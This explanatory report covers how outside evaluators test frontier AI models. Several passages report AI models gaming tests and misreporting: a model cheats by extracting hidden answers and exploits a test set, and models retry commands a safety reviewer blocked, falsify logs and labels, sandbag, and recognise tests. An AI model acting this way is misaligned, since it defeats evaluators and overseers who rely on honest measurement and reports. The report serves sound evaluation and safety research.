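# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI: what the evaluators do and how outside researchers can take part

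## Who evaluates frontier AI from outside, and what an evaluation consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test these models or review how developers handle them, and are neither the developer nor its customers. Most of their work concerns severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, computer intrusion, AI systems that speed up AI research beyond human control, and models that deceive the people who run them. Outside researchers do not work for an evaluator or a developer or have an agreement with one. They rely on what those organisations publish and on models that anyone can use.

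Developers also test their own models and report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. But a developer that does this is judging a product it wants to sell, and it holds most of the evidence, such as unreleased versions of the model, training data, and records of what the model did inside the company. Much of that evidence will never become public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this as the company's reason for giving evaluators access. Some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

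*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year of the British government's AI Security Institute, argues more broadly that having more teams work on evaluation improves the methods and gives governments some warning of what is coming. The institute also thought the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a model as safe. That still seems right, for reasons that become clear when one follows an actual evaluation from start to finish.

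### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, so evaluators put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and tuning to bring out the model's best performance.

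A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A model might be able to lie to its user but rarely do so, or lie mainly when honesty would interfere with its goal.

Safeguard evaluations test the measures meant to stop a model from being misused or causing harm, such as trained refusals and output filters. Testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

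Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. Evaluators measuring capability want the safeguards off, because a refusal hides whether the model can do the task, while those testing safeguards need the ones that users will encounter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, groups working on cybersecurity and biology got both versions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

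### The evaluators

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, listed the organisations that had tested GPT-5. Eight of the eleven evaluators in the table are on that list. The other three, Transluce, Goodfire and Faculty, became prominent through agreements with developers in autumn 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe Transluce's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers Faculty's work at Anthropic.

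| Evaluator | Kind | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Whether models can automate AI research, copy and sustain themselves without human help, or sabotage work |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit by origin | Covert and deceptive behaviour |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Whether a developer's own tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks, through question sets, agent tasks and manual probing |
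| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Whether jailbreaks defeat safeguards, especially in biology |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; strength of safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; safeguards |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Company | Hacking skills: evading detection, attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws |
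| Gray Swan | Company | Jailbreaks, and malicious instructions planted in text that a model reads |
| Goodfire | Company | The internal workings of models during training |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Company | General model evaluations, attacks on safeguards, whether models behave as intended |

Evaluators' roles overlap. Apollo Research now offers a monitoring product, and the UK AI Security Institute, which mostly tested GPT-5 for dangerous skills, examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour such as self-preservation. Government bodies can add knowledge that others lack. The institute, for example, says it can use national security information in its tests. The GPT-5 list also includes Microsoft's red team, whose status as an outside evaluator is questionable because Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models.

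Coverage varied widely across developers. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested their models but did not name the testers. For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute recorded no mention of external evaluators. An evaluator can still test a released model without its developer's help, and METR lists three reports on Chinese models that it produced this way.

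### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed an ordinary procedure, though the result was unusually messy. It began with a standard non-disclosure agreement, which let OpenAI share confidential material and gave the company a say in what METR published (METR, 2026). In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, for example, unreleased models and their outputs count as confidential, and the evaluator must submit any publication for written approval.

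OpenAI then gave METR the final checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and a "railfree" version, presumably one with safeguards removed. METR used both through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its own agent software and a set of updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

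Outside evaluators usually have little time to test a model before its release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous pre-release access any of them had was two to three weeks for GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI Security Institute planned its testing in tiers to fit such short periods. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to another week or two of manual work, and a serious one to several weeks of expert probing, sometimes including studies of whether people do a task better with the model's help.

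METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out, complicated the estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

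The score therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts, and the model's propensity to cheat made its capability hard to measure. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, so wide that it provides almost no information. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

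METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR also relied on OpenAI in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which listed assurances from the company that METR had not verified but assumed were true. These included assurances that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. The report did not examine alignment, misuse or persuasion, so its finding of low risk did not cover them.

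OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's write-up of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before it was published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and not interfere with its judgements about risk, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion based on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

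METR published its findings on 26 June 2026. Developers' system cards also often report outside results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, has separate entries for tests by CAISI, Irregular and the UK institute. A summary in a card is weaker evidence than the evaluator's own report because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its cards.

### Three jobs an outside assessment can do

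In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sorts outside work by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. An outside evaluator may rerun the developer's tests, examine whether those tests measure what they are meant to measure, or check the reasoning that leads from the results to the safety conclusion. METR (2026) checked the reasoning in a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a written argument about how much risk the company's models pose. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In the original version of its review, METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

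Sometimes confirmation is the only practical option. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few organisations outside the big developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI sent its methods and results to outside assessors over several weeks, changed the training procedure in response to their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, reading about a test does not reveal mistakes in how it was run. Rerunning the test would reveal them, but that requires a near-identical model and complete documentation, and outsiders often get neither.

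A robustness assessment applies the evaluator's own methods to the same safety question. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI included among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Attempts by outsiders to break safeguards are another. If separate teams using separate methods reach similar answers, those answers deserve more trust.

In what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, outsiders provide expertise that the developer lacks. For example, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios, from start to finish, on a version of the model that refuses nothing. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI doesn't call this supplementation, but the term fits. Such work is useful, though the Forum says it is less about evaluating safety claims than about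 designing specialised tests or adding capacity. When a system card mentions "external testing", it helps to find out which of these jobs the outsiders did, since a panel that helped with the developer's tests has not necessarily checked the developer's conclusions.

### From ARC Evals to desks inside the companies

METR's list of model evaluations starts on 17 March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. The group was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Later that year it became a separate organisation and took the name METR. The UK government's AI Safety Institute began work in November 2023. Within about a year it had reported results on four large language models and tested several others before release. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

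METR lists no further reports until August 2024, after which they appear every few months. From October 2025 its record also includes reviews of developers' methods and risk reports. These were followed by an attempt to break Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in August 2026 by an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators were spending more of their effort on the developer's conduct and evidence, and they can learn little about either from API access to a model.

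Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for embedded evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The incident arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. METR had made a similar point in June. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. But if a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might have improved or might have learned to avoid detection, and METR saw no way to tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

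Developers began to grant some of that access in autumn 2026 through embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started, and CNA reported that six of them had company hardware and office space. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first stints are small: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months, and Transluce agreed to six weeks. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers told reporters that OpenAI's programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

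## How evaluators measure what a model can do

A raw test score means little by itself. A model may solve 70% of one set of problems and 30% of another only because the second set is harder, and a set that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at METR, wanted one scale for models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they chose human working time as the scale and introduced the 50% time horizon.

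METR's chart of these horizons is now its best-known work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors poring over it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. The chart shows one dot per model. METR calculates each dot using a set of tasks, several hundred human attempts, repeated runs of the model and a fitted curve. Choices at every stage can move the dot.

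### Tasks, people and runs

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. METR added these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. A task in the middle of the range takes people 56 minutes and involves writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with the conversion rules inferred from examples.

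A computer scores every task, which makes it easier to run many models many times but excludes work whose quality only a person can judge.

METR then pays skilled people to make timed attempts at the tasks, called human baselines. The baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR's researchers estimated the times for the 21 tasks that had no baseline.

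The average completion time counts only people's successful attempts, which were 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. If the people who fail are mostly those who would have needed longest, the recorded times are too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changes doubling times by less than 10%.

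How long a task takes also depends on what the people doing it already know. The baseliners knew their field but not the particular code. When METR tried its method on a small set of its own internal software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A "four-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer four hours, and someone who works with that code every day might finish it in under an hour.

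A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to the model. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and each agent attempts each task about eight times.

METR turns every result into a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the agent succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine similar tasks count as three.

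### Fitting the curve

The longer a task takes people, the less often models complete it. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. METR knows t and the agent's successes and failures, and fits h and b to them. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm. If the base is 2, the odds of success fall by a factor of exp(b) each time t doubles.

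Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. For a four-hour task, log2 h − log2 t is −1, since four hours is one doubling beyond the horizon. The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
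| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It fails a third of the one-hour tasks, yet has nearly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that fills a working day, so saying that it "can do two-hour tasks" would be misleading.

People who want to rely on a model care more about the task lengths at which it usually succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% horizon as the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. The odds of success at that point are four to one, so in the example log2 h − log2 t must be ln(4) / 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings. That makes the task about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a slope of 0.6 is realistic.

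On the example curve, the 95% horizon is only four minutes. That figure would matter a great deal to anyone planning to leave a model unsupervised, but Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too few tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence.

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculated the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and measuring how much the doubling time varied.

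The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a sample that happens to contain harder tasks lowers every model's horizon but barely changes the trend's slope.

Changing the tasks can still change the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI.

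### Elicitation

A model's result also depends on elicitation, which includes the choice of scaffold and the amount of computing the model may use on each attempt. Poor elicitation makes the model seem less capable than it is. A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, better tools or scaffold, more computing, or testers who have more time.

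The formula shows roughly how much this can matter. Suppose a clumsier scaffold lowers the success rate of the model with the two-hour horizon from 50% to 35% on two-hour tasks. With the same slope, its measured horizon drops to one hour. At the original doubling time, this would make the model look about seven months less advanced than it is.

Reading failed runs helps testers tell a weak model from a weak setup. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4's most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed, which it did in 12 runs. o1 did this in only two runs, but gave up too early in 16. Some of this may reflect a real limit of o1, but an agent that stops too soon might do better if told to keep going and check its work. A tester who sees half the failures end this way should try adding that instruction before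 trusting the score.

Developers usually know best how to run their own models, so it mattered that METR had OpenAI's setup guide when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also has its own harness, called ReAct after a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Running every model on one harness makes comparisons fairer in one sense, because differences in software cannot explain differences in scores. But a model trained for different software may do worse than it could. For assessing danger, it seems better to use the best available setup for each model, even if that makes the models harder to rank.

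More elicitation doesn't always make a measurement more accurate. METR believes that its prompts and the wording of its task instructions affect how often models cheat. For example, telling a model to get the highest possible score might encourage it to try harder but also to break rules more often.

### Where the tasks run out

METR needs a model's failures as well as its successes to position the curve. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so the data no longer placed a firm upper limit on their abilities. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

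The interval is so wide because solving a few more or fewer tasks changes the estimated horizon a lot. On ten tasks that each take people 16 hours, with the slope still at 0.6, a model with a 5-hour horizon should solve about three, a model with a 12-hour horizon about four, and a model with a 66-hour horizon about eight. Tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for models that luck in the choice of tasks can account for a good part of that five-task difference.

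METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. David Rein of METR said of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Lee notes that this apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

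The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours of work. Suppose METR wants three successful baselines for a task that takes a full working week. If half of all attempts fail, as in the original study, it needs about six attempts. If the people who fail also work the full week, the six attempts take 240 hours, almost a tenth of the human time spent on the entire original suite. METR can instead estimate how long the task takes people, but then both the model's score and the task's position on the scale are uncertain.

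Other evaluators face the same problem as METR. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that tests grow more expensive as models improve. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. To show that a model cannot do something dangerous, an evaluator has to keep finding tasks that the model fails, and each round costs more than the last.

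### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol reached this ceiling in June 2026 and also cheated often, which made its time horizon even harder to measure. METR's three estimates ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating.

METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, so METR records a model as unable to do a task that it might have been able to do honestly. A developer could then raise a model's measured time horizon by training it to cheat less, without making it any more capable. Counting cheating runs as successes would overstate the model's ability, since a model that copies an expected answer has not done the work that took a person two days.

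Leaving the runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it also removed all the data on several long tasks that helped show where the model starts to fail. The remaining data barely constrain the curve, so the upper end of the confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The choice of rule changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) would put it far ahead of both.

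All three figures also assume that METR caught the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success. Some of the cheating also took skill. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set. An evaluator worried about computer intrusion would regard that as evidence of capability, but under the standard rule it lowers the model's score.

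### Judgement and real research work

METR published a new set of capability results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research, using a measure called MCI in addition to the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks should take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended.

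Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks test abilities that automatic scoring cannot, but somewhat less precisely. A score of zero shows that the models fall short of the researchers' standard but not by how much, so it might hide a good deal of progress from one model to the next. The result also depends on who grades the designs and what they consider useful. Still, METR's staff design evaluations as part of their daily work, so they can judge these designs better than they could judge most things.

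A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check METR's original tasks, so METR's time horizon may have been measuring the kind of work that training improves fastest.

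Kwa and colleagues had looked for such an effect in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so unrealistic that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

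Figures from inside a developer allow a rough check on METR's measurements. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents at the company succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. On METR's curve, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed at about 77% of the first group and 65% of the second. Real research was evidently a good deal harder for the agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

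The rates had risen quickly, however, from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, compared with about four months on METR's chart before the November update. Two points are barely enough for a fit, the human times are estimates, and OpenAI's staff may have learned over those months which tasks to hand over. But the numbers resemble Kwa and colleagues' result for messy tasks, with a much lower level and a broadly similar rate of growth.

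An average also hides large differences between kinds of work, so a single horizon for "AI research" would describe none of them well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by how far an agent gets through an attack, rather than by how long the work would take a person. It built a cyber range, an isolated network that imitates a company's systems, and divided a complete attack on it into 32 steps. The agent starts as an outsider and tries to gain full control of the network. The institute records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

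In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed 1.7 attack steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the models could do. Raising the budget is the simplest form of elicitation, and an attacker needs only money to do the same.

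No model in that study finished the attack. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10 runs. Ten runs per model are too few to tell which is better at this task, but they show that both could finish the attack on this network.

Counting steps gives more information than METR's scoring because it records how far an agent got, even if it failed to finish. But the steps vary in difficulty, so a model that goes from 10 steps to 20 has not necessarily become twice as good. METR can also average over many tasks, whereas the range has only one scenario, so a model that happens to be good or bad at one stage of the attack will get a misleading total.

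The range also had no defenders, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. A completed run therefore shows that a model can string many kinds of hacking together against a weakly defended network. Whether it could do the same against a company with an alert security team is still unknown.

### Questions for virologists

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test uses a simpler format. It has 322 questions, many with images, about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it (Götting et al., 2025, *Virology Capabilities Test*). Dozens of expert virologists helped write them. The questions are meant to test practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab and that textbooks tend to leave out.

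The human baseline in this study is a score and doesn't measure time. Virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions in their own fields.

Without the expert baseline, o3's score of 43.8% would look poor. The experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, so the comparison is hard to dismiss as unfair to them. However, it covers only written questions, so o3's higher score does not mean it is a better virologist.

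In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked whether biological tests of this kind measure the risk that someone will develop a weapon. Developing one requires materials, equipment, manual skill and success at a long series of steps, and a model that answers questions well provides only part of what is needed. Studies that give people real tasks, with and without a model's help, come closer to measuring the risk, but they are slow and expensive.

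A low score on a question test is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that does badly despite good elicitation probably can't give much expert help, which is somewhat reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance, but the evaluator still doesn't know how much a malicious novice could achieve with the model.

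## How evaluators test a model's behaviour and its safeguards

A propensity test puts a model in a situation where misconduct would help it. Evaluators run the situation many times and count how often the model misbehaves.

### Building the temptation

In a test called Log Falsification, a model must record measurements, some of which exceed a required limit. Honest entries will bring a penalty, so the model has a reason to falsify the log. The instructions also assign a goal and strongly urge the model to pursue it.

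The test comes from a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models against scheming (covertly pursuing goals). *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes several others from the same set. One assigns an impossible coding task and checks whether the model claims to have finished it. In another, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will lead to the removal of its abilities, and the evaluators check whether it answers badly on purpose (sandbagging). Neither test gives the model an explicit goal, so any misconduct is less a result of the prompt.

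The wording of a goal greatly affects how often a model deceives. In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 was deceptive in 3.4% of Log Falsification runs when the prompt stated its goal weakly. Telling a model that nothing else matters raised deception rates substantially. Strong wording shows how a model behaves under pressure, but most people give instructions that are closer to the weak wording.

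Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how models respond when a second model, which reviews risky commands, has just blocked one. A model passes if it stops or finds a safer method, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never failed. Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries. It exploited a gap in only 0.3% of cases, so it would have looked much better if only exploits had counted as misconduct.

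Evaluators often can't tell from an action why the model took it. A wrong number in a log may be a lie or a mistake, so they also read the model's chain of thought. With thousands of runs, they usually have another model flag suspicious passages first. They can read the chain of thought only if the developer shares it, and Apollo had it for Astra but not for Sol. The text can be hard to interpret even when it is shared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that one OpenAI model had started using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, which they noticed only after a lot of manual reading. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

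### What a low rate can establish

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments over three days. In one, the model labelled data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol, so chance does not explain the difference.

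Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with a prompt that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing. With 95% confidence, this rules out a rate above about 0.015%, or one in 6,700, but not a lower rate. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

Such precision applies only to the scenario tested. An evaluator who runs one scenario another 20,000 times learns almost nothing about how the model would respond to a different temptation. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo had little time, and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

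### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Apollo measures how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Earlier in 2026, Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points out.

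There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 anti-scheming study, OpenAI's o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and such reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. Suspecting a test may not always improve a model's behaviour, since the model may guess wrongly what the test rewards, or behave carelessly because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real.

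Suppose a model recognises half its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%, half of what it would be if the model never suspected a test. That error would be tolerable. But if the model also silently recognises most of the remaining tests, the true rate could be many times higher, and counting the times it says it is being tested would not reveal this.

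One remedy is to leave out the runs in which the model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. OpenAI did this in a simulation built from 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. It kept each earlier conversation and had the models Astra and Sol each write a new final turn. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore does not seem to explain why Astra received fewer flags.

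Evaluators also try to make tests harder for models to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) extended Petri, an open-source program for alignment testing, with a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings. OpenAI checked how realistic its own simulation was by showing Sol a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

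Another method is to reverse the incentive and keep the rest of the test the same. In a variant of the sandbagging test, a low score, rather than a high one, blocks the model's deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used both versions to study o3 during training. The model's talk of being evaluated increased significantly only in the original version, where doing badly would help it, so the word "evaluation" in the prompt cannot by itself explain the difference.

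### How training changes behaviour

o3 became more aware of being tested during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found an increase on capability tests in a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how something outside the scenario will grade or monitor the model. Metagaming also rose in Log Falsification, where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning was not the cause.

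OpenAI's post also compares the model at the end of this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training. In Log Falsification, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the sandbagging test, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

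Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether, after the later training, o3 had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Training a model not to write such thoughts could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to avoid detection. An evaluator who saw only the Log Falsification result would think the training had worked extremely well, as it may have on that test.

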